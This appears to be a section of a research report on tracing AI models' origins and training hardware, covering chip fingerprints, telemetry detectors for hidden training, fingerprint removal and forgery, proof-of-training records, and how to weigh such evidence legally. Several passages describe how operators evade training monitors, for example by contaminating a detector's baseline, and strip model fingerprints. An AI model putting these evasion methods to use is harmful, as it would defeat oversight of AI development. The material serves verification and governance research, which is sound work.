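On 23 February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official said that the chips were probably in a DeepSeek data centre in Inner Mongolia, and that DeepSeek was expected to remove technical signs that it had used American chips. The official did not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. NVIDIA declined to comment.

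At that point, the public had two anonymous accounts and no way to check either. The accounts might have shared a source, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. Seven months after DeepSeek released V4 in April, DePue's analysis provided evidence that anyone can check. If DeepSeek did try to remove the signs of American chips, it left the starting values in place.

The fingerprint supports the official's claim about the type of chip, but provides no evidence for the claim about Inner Mongolia. The Blackwell chips could have been in a data centre outside China. *Заборонені чіпи Nvidia стоять за найпотужнішими моделями штучного інтелекту в Китаї* (Сизов, 2026) notes that this arrangement is popular among Chinese companies. Smuggling also happens on a large scale. The same article cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about two million advanced chips reached China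 in 2024 and 2025 through schemes that hid their destination. This makes smuggling more plausible in general, but doesn't show that DeepSeek used smuggled chips.

There is good evidence that DeepSeek had access to Blackwell chips for V4, and it probably used them for most of the training. Claims about where the chips are and how DeepSeek got access to them still rely on anonymous sources.

### What inspectors could measure inside a data centre

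An inspector who is present during training can collect much better evidence. Scher and Thiergart suggest counting the chips, installing cameras so that nobody can move them unnoticed, and interviewing staff. The operator would also keep a record of what each chip did, and the inspector would rerun some of the listed jobs to check it. If the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a large training run, the operator could not have hidden one.

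Physical measurements could help check the register. Training uses more energy than running a model on the same text because it adds a backward pass through the network. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine readings once a second, such as power, temperature and memory use, all of which NVIDIA GPUs already provide. They collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, then trained a classifier to distinguish training from other workloads.

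The classifier was right 98.2% of the time, with a false positive rate of 3.06%. The team also tried 20 families of tricks for disguising training, such as mixing it with other work or imitating cryptocurrency mining. The classifier detected most tricks it had not seen before, but its accuracy on the hardest cases was between 43% and 87%. The hardware would also need special protection to prevent the operator from falsifying the readings.

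A sensor outside the chip avoids that last problem. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a probe clamped around an H200 GPU's power cable to measure the current about 200,000 times a second. The detector learned the pattern of current produced by the operator's declared work and raised an alarm at anything different, so it needed no examples of cheating. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds.

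The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That rate is low for one GPU, but 2,500 GPUs would produce about 280 false alarms an hour at the same rate. The experiment also used a small model, with 168 million parameters, and large training runs spread over many chips may look different.

A more serious weakness is that the detector learns from a recording of declared work. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the detector treats training as normal. Adding 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches that set the alarm threshold made the detector miss one kind of hidden training completely. The detector raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so false alarms would not have warned the inspector. Running a known training job as a test exposes some faults of this kind, but it didn't expose this one.

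These methods can't help with a model that already exists, because the current and temperature changes disappear when the job ends. If nobody measured them while DeepSeek trained V4, inspecting the chips later can't recover them. Even saved readings would show only that the chips were training something, not that the result was V4. To link the chips to V4, an inspector would also have needed to record hashes of the weights saved during the run. An analyst could then match those hashes with the developer's saved copies and trace the copies to the published model.

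## Check for removed or forged evidence and test the developer's reply

Most of the tests so far assume that nobody has interfered with the evidence. In a dispute, the suspect model's developer may have removed signs of its origin, or an accuser may have built a test that almost any model would fail. Two models may also share a feature only because both learned from the same public text or the same third model. The analyst should rule these out before accepting a match, then check any records the developer offers in reply.

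### When the operator hides the evidence

Designers of fingerprints mostly test them against ordinary changes, such as fine-tuning and merging. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) studies an operator trying to avoid detection. The operator has the model's weights and knows how the fingerprinting scheme works, but doesn't know the owner's secret prompts. The owner can only query the operator's service.

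The team tested ten fingerprinting schemes on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 chat models of roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters. Every fingerprint check failed for eight of them, and 94% failed for a ninth. The models generally lost less than a tenth of their benchmark performance, so customers might not notice the loss.

The tenth scheme, a statistical watermark that appears mainly in replies on one subject, did better. Its checks failed 65% of the time, but the owner could still identify the model from many replies. A reply passes the check if its p-value is below 0.01, so an unrelated model should pass about once in 100 replies, and this one about 35 times. The owner would have to ask enough questions before the operator worked out the subject and blocked it.

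Designers' own tests tend to be less demanding. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), a similar watermark survived every change its designers tried. The evidence for *SELF* (2025), a fingerprint computed from the weights, also comes from its designers. They found that an opponent who knew the whole scheme would badly damage the model before hiding its origin. This result is encouraging for weight comparison, which Nasery and colleagues didn't test, but outsiders should try to defeat it too.

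An operator can also make one model pass for another, for example to sell a cheap model as an expensive one. In *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026), four black-box tests misidentified a disguised model, although the researchers lacked the computing power to try this with the largest models. So even a match based on outputs can be wrong if the operator forged it.

The possibility that someone removed evidence mainly affects how to interpret a negative result. *Stemma* found about 88% of related pairs at a 1% false positive rate, so 12% of related pairs and 99% of unrelated pairs would test negative. A negative result is therefore fairly good evidence against a link. If an operator's precautions cut the detection rate to 5%, then 95% of related pairs and 99% of unrelated pairs would test negative, and a negative result would be almost no evidence against a link.

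Many developers don't take such precautions. In 2024, Llama3-V's developers withdrew the model after outsiders used black-box fingerprints to show that it derived from another open model, which the developers hadn't credited.

### How an accuser can convict an unrelated model

In a typical ownership test, the accuser gives a judge a list of inputs and the unusual answers its own model produces. If the suspect model gives enough of the same answers, the judge concludes that it came from the accuser's model. The test works only if unrelated models answer differently, and a dishonest accuser can choose inputs that they answer the same way.

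*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed this with image-recognition models. Small changes to a picture can make a model mislabel it, and the altered picture often misleads models that other people trained separately. The researchers used their own models to make 100 such pictures, then presented them as proof of ownership. With a moderate threshold for a match, the false claim succeeded under all six ownership schemes they tested.

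The false-claim attack also succeeded against Rekognition, a commercial Amazon service whose training data and design the team didn't know. Under five of the schemes, about 68% of the service's answers matched the accuser's list, which exceeded even the strictest thresholds of 2% to 59%. Making the pictures took less than 20 minutes on one GPU, not counting the time to train helper models. *FIT-Print* (2025) found that three more test-based methods were vulnerable to false claims.

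An accuser could try something similar with prompts, though Liu and colleagues didn't test language models. Suppose Willow's developer submits 40 prompts, and Plover and Willow agree on 39 of them. That agreement is much less convincing if five unrelated models each agree with Willow on at least 36 of the same prompts.

One safeguard is for the accuser to publish a dated hash of its model and test before the suspect's release. The hash fixes both without revealing them, so the accuser can't later build the test by studying the suspect. But a date alone doesn't stop the attack on image models, because Liu and colleagues developed it under the assumption that the accuser must prepare everything in advance.

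The judge must therefore also run the test on unrelated models. An accuser who prepares in advance needs inputs that mislead almost any model, so the unrelated models will fail the test too, exposing the forgery. Without the date, the accuser could tailor the inputs to the suspect alone, and testing unrelated models would not reveal the forgery. The judge should also limit the number of attempts, since an accuser who can keep trying may learn to evade this check.

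A neutral party can also choose the test inputs itself. For natural fingerprints, it can do this after the dispute begins, provided the accuser committed to its model beforehand. For many watermarks, the neutral party would have to choose the secret inputs before the owner trains them into the model, which means extra work for every model even though few end up in a dispute. Some schemes can't use this safeguard. For example, if a test relies on the accuser's training data, the accuser can manipulate that data in advance.

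### Likeness with an innocent cause

An honest accuser can get a false match too. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) points out that unrelated models may answer ordinary questions identically because they share public knowledge. Liu and colleagues note that a test of whether a suspect model learned from the owner's training data can also give a false positive for an independent model if its developer happened to use similar data.

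Distillation is widespread, and one teacher model's habits can reach many models through public datasets, which makes it harder to tell whether a model learned from that teacher directly. Suppose a phrase typical of Cedar appears in 40% of Plover's long replies, but in only 5% of those from models released three years earlier. This comparison suggests that Plover was distilled from Cedar. But if the phrase also appears in 35% of replies from current models that never used Cedar directly, most of that evidence disappears. The comparison models should therefore be about as old as the suspect and, where possible, trained on the same public datasets.

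### A signature that is hard to forge

Anyone who can query a model can record its natural habits and claim them as a fingerprint, which is why *iSeal* (2025) describes such fingerprints as lacking resistance to forgery. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, found a feature that is much harder to fake. It comes from the last two steps of the calculation in nearly all current language models. The first is a normalization layer, which gives the model's internal list of numbers, x, a fixed length. In a simplified form with length 1, the scores for all possible next tokens are

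> scores = W(γx + β), where ‖x‖ = 1

Here γ stretches each number in x, β shifts it, and the matrix W turns the result into one score per token. All lists of numbers whose squares sum to 1 lie on a sphere, and stretching and rotating a sphere gives an ellipse in many dimensions. Every set of scores the model produces therefore lies on the model's own ellipse.

To check an output, the analyst reverses these steps and measures the length of the result. Suppose a toy model has two dimensions, no shift, and a final layer that multiplies them by 3 and 1. The output (1.8, 0.8) becomes (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, so it is consistent with this model. The output (1.8, 0.5) becomes (0.6, 0.5), which has length 0.78, so another model must have produced it.

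Finlayson and colleagues tried this on four open models. The model that produced an output always fitted it best, by several orders of magnitude. The test even distinguished the finished Olmo 2 from the last copy saved before it. The test needs only one token, as long as the analyst has the probabilities of all the candidates for that token.

A forger without the weights would have to work out the ellipse from the model's outputs. For an internal list of d numbers, that takes about d(d + 3)/2 outputs, or 8.4 million for Llama 3 8B. The team estimated that collecting enough outputs would cost more than $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and about $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. Calculating the larger model's ellipse would then take thousands of years with the team's program. A faster method may exist, so this difficulty isn't a cryptographic guarantee against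 forgery.

The checker needs the final layer's parameters and an API that reveals token probabilities, but not the prompt or most of the weights. In 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that allowed this, and only for a few models and through workarounds. Anyone who downloads an open model's weights can forge its signature. Changes to the parameters or outputs can also erase the signature, so it is useful for showing that an output came from one exact model, but not for finding that model's descendants.

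### What Upstage showed

An accused developer can answer with records of the training run. At a public session on 2 January 2026, Upstage denied deriving Solar Open from GLM-4.5-Air. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, presented training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Digital Today reported that about 70 people from industry and government attended and about 2,000 watched online.

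Kim said Upstage had trained the model for three months from random starting weights. KoreaTechDesk reports that he showed loss curves that started high and gradually fell, as expected for a model trained from scratch. With Solar's vocabulary of 196,000 tokens, a model that assigns every token equal probability has a loss of ln(196,000), or about 12.2. A copied model would normally start much lower. However, replacing a copied model's tokenizer could also raise the starting loss, and a developer could invent a curve.

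Early checkpoints are better evidence because outsiders can test them. If Upstage had started from GLM-4.5-Air, the earliest copies of Solar should resemble GLM more closely than the finished model does. Press accounts of the session describe Upstage presenting its records but don't mention outsiders rerunning any of the training. The ministry running the contest announced another round of verification, whose criteria were random starting weights and complete traceability. Upstage then advanced to the second stage, as Digital Today reported in *government to add one elite team in homegrown foundation model project*.

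Developers should have such records ready before anyone asks. Naver Cloud told the ministry that it had its own image encoder and had made little use of Qwen's, but only after the evaluation had started. The Asia Business Daily reported that the ministry therefore disregarded the explanation.

### Records that others can check

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what a developer can record and sign during training: the versions of the data and code, the software, the settings, the type of chip, the start and end times, and hashes of the logs and finished weights. The signature shows who made the statement and which file it refers to, but a developer can sign a false statement.

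Rerunning part of the training is a stronger check. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer divides the run into short segments. At the start and end of each, it saves the weights and the training program's internal state, along with a list of the data used. At regular intervals, the developer combines the hashes of these records into one short code and publishes it. An examiner picks segments at random, reruns them from the saved starting points and checks whether they end at the recorded weights, allowing for small rounding differences between chips.

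The chance of catching a false record depends on how much of it is false. If a share f of the segments is false and the examiner checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

> 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 5% of the segments in a training record are false, 60 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one segment in a thousand is false, the chance is 6%. A developer who copied another model may need to falsify only the beginning of the record, so the examiner should always check the first segment and regenerate the starting weights from the recorded random seed.

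A record that passes the check may still be false. *Proof-of-learning*, an early scheme of this kind, assumed that forging a valid record would take at least as much work as training the model, but Liu and colleagues cite later work that did it with less. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore recommends further constraints that make it harder to invent a second training history that passes. For example, the developer might have to show that it shuffled the data at random, and the performance of its checkpoints might have to improve at a plausible rate.

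### What proof of training costs

Saving every checkpoint of a large model takes a great deal of storage. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that needs less. It records a compact fingerprint of the weights at each update in a signed log, and replays about 1% of the updates during training. For the largest model tested, which had 2 billion parameters, this increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. If the same overhead applied to DeepSeek-V3's $5.576 million run, the extra time would cost about $1 million. The faster version of the system relies on a sealed program that the developer can't alter, even though it runs on the developer's own computers.

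A zero-knowledge proof avoids this reliance on a sealed program. It is a mathematical proof that a calculation was correct, and an auditor can check it without seeing the private inputs or repeating the calculation. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies such proofs to language models, so that a developer can't secretly swap out the weights it committed to.

An auditor can check such a proof without matching the developer's computing power, but producing one is slow. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second to prove each update of a 10-million-parameter model. If the time grew in proportion to model size, proving 100,000 updates of an 8-billion-parameter model would take up to two and a half years on the same hardware.

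Liu and Sharma think these methods are usually too slow to be practical, though they also cite *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 paper by Peigné, Nguyen and Wang. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) ranks cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware. For now, an accused developer is more likely to be able to offer a rerun.

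### Proving a case without publishing secrets

Both sides may have to reveal secrets to prove their case. An owner that publishes its fingerprint prompts shows every other operator which prompts to block. If its model is closed, a public comparison would also require it to release the weights it wants to protect. The accused developer may have to disclose data, settings and methods that competitors would like to copy, so its refusal to publish them isn't good evidence of guilt.

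A neutral examiner can limit what each side reveals. Both sides first publish hashes of their weights, so neither can switch files later. The examiner then compares the weights in private and publishes only the method, the controls and the result. Scher and Thiergart suggest a similar arrangement for reruns, in which the developer sends the full training record to a data centre that both sides trust.

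The examiner must also check that the accused has handed over the weights it uses. The examiner can send the same prompts to the public service and the submitted copy, then compare the responses. If the service reveals token probabilities, Finlayson and colleagues' signature could provide a further check, because the service's outputs should lie on the ellipse defined by the submitted final layer if the weights match.

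Distillation is harder to disprove, since even a perfect record of training on a text doesn't show who wrote it. The owner of the supposed teacher model could give the examiner the answers it sent to suspicious accounts, and the examiner could search the accused developer's training data for them. Liu and Sharma's log allows exact searches like this. But an exact search would miss answers that the developer had reworded, so finding no matches would rule out only direct copying of the listed answers.

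## Combine the evidence into a stated confidence

An analyst who has finished these checks may have several pieces of evidence for one claim, some strong and some weak. To combine them, the analyst can give each one a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The ratio shows how far the evidence should change the odds:

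> odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

For a test that reports a match or no match, the ratio for a match is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. The multiple-choice test *Stemma* found 88% of related pairs at a false positive rate of 1%, so a match has a ratio of 88. Suppose that before the test, an analyst saw a 10% chance that Plover descended from Willow, which is odds of 1 to 9. A match raises the odds to 88 to 9, or a probability of 91%. If there is no match, the ratio is 12% divided by 99%, or about 0.12, and the probability falls to just over 1%.

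The prior odds, or the odds before the evidence, depend on what else the analyst knows, such as how many models of that size and date descend from Willow. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), points out that people may hold very different beliefs about these odds. An analyst should therefore report the ratio as well as the final probability, so that a reader with different prior odds can redo the multiplication.

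### Why a tiny p-value is not the probability of innocence

A p-value is the probability of such a result if there is no link. People often misread it as the probability that there is no link, given the result. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, calls this kind of mistake the transposed conditional, or the prosecutor's fallacy.

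Suppose 10 of the 1,000 models on a website descend from Willow. An analyst tests all 1,000 with a method that detects 88% of descendants and has a false positive rate of 1%. The method flags about 9 of the 10 descendants, but also about 10 of the 990 other models. Every flagged model has a p-value of 0.01 or less, yet more than half of them do not descend from Willow.

Something other than the alleged link can also produce a small p-value. When Rawat and colleagues checked for o1's unusual characters, all four known students of o1 had p-values below 10⁻¹⁵. But of the nine models not expected to have learned from o1, three also had p-values below 5%, including Google's Gemma 3 12B at 5 × 10⁻¹¹. A significant result therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 3. The size of the gap separated the two groups much better.

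When a p-value is extremely small, ordinary mistakes are a bigger risk than chance. The comparison of miqu with Llama 2 gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷, but people mix up files far more often than that. PCAST makes the same point about DNA, where human and technical failures may be hundreds of times more common than coincidental matches. If mix-ups cause false matches in one comparison in 1,000, the likelihood ratio can't be much higher than 1,000, whatever the p-value. Having a second analyst repeat the comparison with fresh downloads adds more confidence than a smaller p-value would.

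A similarity score between two models isn't the probability that they are related. *86% fake* (Zotovic, Pusey and Ramkissoon, 2026) describes deepfake detectors that report an 86% likelihood that a video is fake without accounting for harmless causes such as compression. To turn a similarity score into a likelihood ratio, an analyst has to know how often related and unrelated models each reach that score.

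### How a search weakens a match

Comparing a suspect with 150 unrelated models at a false positive rate of 1% has a 78% chance of producing at least one false match, if the errors are independent. The prior odds should account for such a search. If someone named Willow in advance and the analyst thought the claim as likely as not, a likelihood ratio of 88 would give a probability of 99%. If Willow turned up in a search of 150 models, with no other reason to suspect it, the prior odds would be about 1 to 150 and the same ratio would give 37%. According to PCAST, some statisticians use even prior odds for a single comparison, but 1 to 100,000 for a match from a database of 100,000 samples.

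An example from SWGDAM (2025), a group of forensic DNA specialists in the United States and Canada, shows how high the ratio can get by chance. It compares a DNA mixture with the profiles of people who did not contribute to it. The highest ratio was 0.28 among 1,000 profiles, 85 among 10,000 and 34,000 among 100,000. A ratio of 85 is therefore fairly good evidence that a suspect chosen in advance contributed to the mixture, but it is unremarkable as the highest of 10,000.

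Qiu and colleagues describe provenance tools as a preliminary screen, followed by checks that take more resources. After a search, the analyst should test the leading candidate again with new prompts and preferably a different method. New prompts reduce the risk of a chance match, but they don't help if the suspect resembles the candidate for another reason, such as shared training data.

### A worked example

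Published error rates often come from too few cases to give a precise likelihood ratio. For example, the distillation test by Rawat and colleagues detected six of R1's seven known students and made no false detections in seven attempts with R1 off the candidate list. Dividing 6/7 by 0/7 gives an infinite ratio, which would make every future detection conclusive.

Seven attempts can't justify that. If the true false positive rate were 35%, the chance of seven attempts without a false detection would be 0.65⁷, or about 5%. The upper limit on the false positive rate, at 95% confidence, is therefore about 35%. An analyst who starts with odds of 1 to 9 and uses this limit gets

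> likelihood ratio = 0.857 / 0.348 ≈ 2.46
>
> odds = 1/9 × 2.46 ≈ 0.27, which is a probability of about 21%

The limit is deliberately pessimistic. A common alternative adds half a case to each count, which gives 6.5 detections and 0.5 false detections, each out of eight. The ratio is then 13 and the probability about 59%. The table shows how much the probability also depends on the prior, with a ratio of 100 for comparison.

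| Probability before the test | Ratio of 2.46 | Ratio of 13 | Ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 12% | 50% |
| 10% | 21% | 59% | 92% |
| 50% | 71% | 93% | 99% |

The ratio could be even lower than 2.46, because the detection rate is uncertain too. Six detections out of seven are compatible with a true rate as low as 48%, and if both rates were at their limits, the ratio would be only 1.4. The seven models also share one teacher, and DeepSeek made six of them, so they provide less information than seven unrelated cases would.

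The ratio is also low for teachers not used to set the test's threshold. The test detected 13 of 19 students and made 5 false detections in 19 attempts with the true teacher removed. This gives a ratio of 2.6, which raises a prior probability of 10% to 22%. If the false positive rate is at its upper limit of 48%, the ratio falls to 1.4.

These averages combine teachers with very different error rates. The test detected all six students of GPT-OSS, but when the team removed GPT-OSS from the list, it named a wrong teacher for four of the six, a ratio of 1.5. For Qwen3-8B, the counts were six and one, a ratio of 6. An analyst who suspects a particular teacher should use that teacher's error rate, even though it comes from fewer cases.

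### What a validated error rate requires

PCAST says that before anyone can rely on a forensic method's error rates, examiners must follow a fixed procedure, including a rule for what counts as a match. Several independent studies must then measure the detection rate and the false positive rate on many independent samples that resemble those in real cases. PCAST also says that experts should give juries the upper 95% limit on the false positive rate, and that the rate must be below 5% for a method to count as reliable.

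A team would need 59 independent tests with no false detections to bring the upper limit on the false-detection rate below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%. Rawat and colleagues' seven real models are far too few for either. *Stemma*'s 672 unrelated pairs aren't independent tests, since they come from only seven model families.

In 2016, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology found that matching bullets to guns fell short of its standard because only one well-designed study had measured the error rate, even though that rate was just 1 in 66. Many tests of model origin are in a similar position, since only the teams that invented them have published error rates.

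Experience can't replace studies that measure error rates. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified that the error rate was 1 in 11 million, but PCAST found two sound studies, and their results meant the rate could be as high as 1 in 306 in one and 1 in 18 in the other.

PCAST also leaves out inconclusive results when it calculates the false positive rate. It gives the example of a method that produced 990 inconclusive results and 10 false matches in 1,000 tests. Reporting a 1% error rate would be misleading, because every conclusive result was wrong. Anyone evaluating a provenance test that often gives no verdict should calculate its false positive rate the same way.

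### Clues with a common cause

An analyst can multiply the ratios of two clues only if the clues are independent. This means that, whether the claim is true or false, seeing one clue doesn't make the other more likely.

Suppose Plover writes in Cedar's style and sometimes calls itself Cedar. Among models trained directly on Cedar's answers, 50% have the style and 40% use the name. Among other models, 5% have the style and 5% use the name. The likelihood ratios are 10 for the style and 8 for the name, and multiplying them gives 80.

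But a model could learn both habits from a public dataset of Cedar's conversations. Suppose that, among models with the style, 75% of those trained directly on Cedar's answers use the name, and so do 60% of the others. The name then multiplies the style's ratio of 10 by only 75/60, or 1.25, for a combined ratio of 12.5. Starting from a prior probability of 10%, the two clues raise it to 58%. Treating them as independent would give 90%, an error the Forensic Science Regulator calls double-counting.

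R1 and the QwQ preview rank high as possible teachers of GPT-OSS, but these rankings carry the same risk because o1 could be the source of both.

Clues are closer to independent if different things would make them wrong. Shared web text could give a model Cedar's style, but it couldn't put false entries in the logs of Cedar's provider. The clues must also concern the same claim. A weight match with Willow and an invoice for NVIDIA chips may be independent, but multiplying their ratios would be meaningless because one is evidence about lineage and the other about hardware.

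### When the dates don't fit

A fact that would be almost impossible if the claim were true can outweigh many weak matches. Suppose someone claimed that QwQ-32B-Preview had learned from R1 and offered five independent clues, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. Together the clues would have a ratio of 3⁵, or 243, enough to raise a prior probability of 10% to 96%. But R1 came out two months after QwQ-32B-Preview, which makes the claim very unlikely despite the clues.

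The preview could have learned from R1 only if one of the dates is wrong or Alibaba had access to R1 before its release. Suppose 1 in 1,000 student models is released before its teacher, compared with half of unrelated models. The dates then have a ratio of 0.001/0.5, or 1/500, which lowers the combined ratio to about 0.49 and the probability to 5%. In a similar example from PCAST, two witnesses place a defendant 1,000 miles from the crime scene, so a match from a test with a false positive rate of 1 in 100 is probably false.

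Dates that fit are much weaker evidence. The final QwQ-32B came out after R1, but if half of unrelated models did too, that order has a likelihood ratio of only 2. The analyst should also check which version each date refers to, because a company can update the model behind an API without changing its name.

### Words for probability and words for evidence

Intelligence agencies have standard terms for how probable a claim is, given all the evidence, while forensic laboratories have standard terms for the likelihood ratio of particular findings. European guidance summarised by NIST, the US standards institute, says a forensic expert should assess the value of the findings and give no opinion on which side's account is true.

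ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, gives each probability term a range:

| Probability | Term | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
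| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

In the worked example, 21% is "unlikely" and 59% is "likely", so an analyst could report either word from the same seven models, depending on how they treat the absence of false detections.

Analysts express this kind of weakness through a separate confidence level, usually low, moderate or high, that rates the basis for a judgment. Sophos, a security company that adapted its scale from intelligence analysis, reserves high confidence for judgments with several consistent, high-quality sources, few gaps and little potential for deception, though even these judgments may be wrong.

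ODNI forbids putting a confidence level and a probability term in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. They still have to be consistent. In an example from the National Intelligence University, an analyst can sensibly judge with moderate confidence that one country will probably invade another, but not with low confidence that it "almost certainly" will, because a weak basis can't justify near-certainty.

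Dark Reading's *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary* reports a debate over whether these probability terms suit questions about past events, such as who carried out an attack. A model's training is also a past event, but the terms can still work for its origin if the report makes clear that they describe uncertainty in the analyst's knowledge.

Forensic scales disagree about what to call the same ratio:

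| Likelihood ratio | Forensic Science Regulator: findings are … if the claim is true | SWGDAM: support for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | No more probable | Uninformative at 1, limited from 2 |
| 3–10 | Slightly more probable | Limited |
| 10–100 | More probable | Limited |
| 100–1,000 | Much more probable | Moderate |
| 1,000–10,000 | Very much more probable | Moderate |
| 10,000–1,000,000 | Not on the scale | Strong |
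| 1,000,000 or more | Not on the scale | Very strong |

On the Forensic Science Regulator's scale, findings with a likelihood ratio of 2.46 don't help to decide between the two sides, while SWGDAM would call them limited support. A report should therefore give the number with the word and show the whole scale. SWGDAM chose "limited" over "weak" partly because readers sometimes take weak evidence for a claim as strong evidence against it. The Regulator warns against using the phrase "consistent with" when an expert has only one side's account, because the findings may be just as consistent with another explanation.

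### Model statements for the three claims

ODNI also asks analysts to explain the basis for their uncertainty, consider alternatives and identify what would change their judgment. A statement about lineage could read:

> The language-model weights in the Plover file of 3 May almost certainly descend from Willow's. Confidence in this judgment is high because two analysts separately matched the models' hidden units, Willow was published first, and none of 20 unrelated models of the same design matched. Evidence that both models descend from an earlier, unpublished model would change this judgment.

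For hardware, the statement should specify the stage of training:

> Plover's fine-tuning probably ran on NVIDIA H100 chips. Confidence is moderate because invoices show that the firm rented such chips at the right time, but no log connects those chips to the Plover file. This judgment does not cover the chips that trained Willow.

For the recipe, a range is more honest than a single term if the error rates are as uncertain as those in the worked example:

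> The test result is about 2.5 to 13 times as likely if Plover's fine-tuning data included Cedar's answers as if it did not. This raises the probability that the data included them from an initial 10% to between 21% and 59%. Confidence in this estimate is low because the error rates come from seven models that all learned from a teacher other than Cedar.

None of these statements is an accusation of theft or breach of contract. Similarly, the Forensic Science Regulator says expert witnesses may testify that a person has a wound, but not that someone committed the crime of wounding.

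## Match the confidence to the action

Whether a probability of 21% or 59% is enough to act on depends on the action. A provider that suspends an account by mistake can restore it the next day, but a court can't give an innocent engineer back years spent in prison. Let W be the harm from acting on a false claim and M the harm from failing to act on a true one. Acting is the better choice if the claim's probability is above

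> W / (W + M)

If wrongly suspending an account does a quarter as much harm as leaving a real distiller connected, the threshold for suspension is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If falsely naming a company does four times as much harm as staying silent about a guilty one, the threshold for naming it is 80%.

### The standards in law

Legal standards follow roughly the same logic, though few are numerical. The table lists them approximately from least to most demanding, using American law except in the last row.

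| Action | How sure the decision-maker must be | Legal text |
|---|---|---|
| Closing an account | Whatever the contract allows, often suspicion | The provider's terms of service |
| Warning the public | No fixed standard, but a false accusation can lead to a lawsuit | Defamation law |
| Interim measures against duty evasion | Reasonable suspicion | 19 U.S.C. § 1517(e) |
| Export listing | Reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts | 15 CFR 744.11(b) |
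| Customs seizure and forfeiture | Probable cause, after which the owner must show that the goods are lawful | 19 U.S.C. § 1615 |
| Final finding of duty evasion | Substantial evidence, meaning enough for a reasonable person to accept | 19 U.S.C. § 1517(c) |
| Winning a civil suit | More likely than not, also called the balance of probabilities | Case law |
| Criminal conviction | Beyond reasonable doubt | *In re Winship* (1970) |
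| Countermeasures between states | No agreed standard, but a state that is wrong breaks the law itself | Article 49 of the UN's Articles on State Responsibility |

Only the civil standard of proof has an obvious number, just over 50%. In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), Judge Jack Weinstein asked his fellow judges to put percentages on the others. Their answers ranged from 76% to 95% for proof beyond reasonable doubt, and from 60% to 75% for "clear and convincing evidence", which falls between the civil and criminal standards. A claim that an analyst rates "very likely" (80–95%) would therefore meet the criminal standard for some judges and not others.

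Different actions also require different proof. In a trade-secret suit, the owner must show that the information was secret and that the defendant obtained it by improper means. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act excludes reverse engineering and independent development from improper means. So even if Cedar's owner proved that Plover had learned from Cedar's answers, the owner could lose if the court found that collecting them was not improper. A breach-of-contract claim would not require proof of improper means, but it could succeed only against someone who had accepted the contract.

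A civil suit can help an accuser with incomplete evidence build a much stronger case. The complaint only has to be plausible to get past the first stage, and the court can then order the defendant to hand over training data and logs.

Criminal cases tend to rely on records like these. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets about Google's AI computing systems. Investigators could trace the files he had uploaded to a personal account, so they didn't have to infer the theft from a finished model.

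Under customs law, officials respond to uncertainty in stages. The law firm Diaz Trade Law explains that U.S. Customs and Border Protection must impose interim measures within 90 days of opening an evasion investigation if it has a reasonable suspicion of evasion. It can demand cash deposits, or full payment before it releases the goods, without first hearing from the importer. The final decision takes longer and needs better evidence. In a case about steel rod from India, the U.S. Department of Commerce filed its allegation in August 2025 and Customs found evasion on 30 July 2026, according to the department's *Commerce Department Secures Win Following First-Time Duty Evasion Filing with CBP* (2026).

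### Megaspeed: a listing based on risk

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains the Entity List, which names organisations that American exporters can supply only with a licence. To add an organisation, the government needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it has acted against American security or foreign policy interests, is doing so, or poses a significant risk of doing so (Federal Register, 2025). The government can therefore list a company that has not yet done anything wrong.

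On 23 November 2026 Commerce added Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of NVIDIA hardware, and six other firms in Southeast Asia to the Entity List because of the risk they posed. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the rule, which cites a "significant risk" that the firms are diverting, or will divert, advanced computing products to unauthorised users. Exporters now need a licence to send the seven firms anything covered by American export rules, and officials will refuse applications by default.

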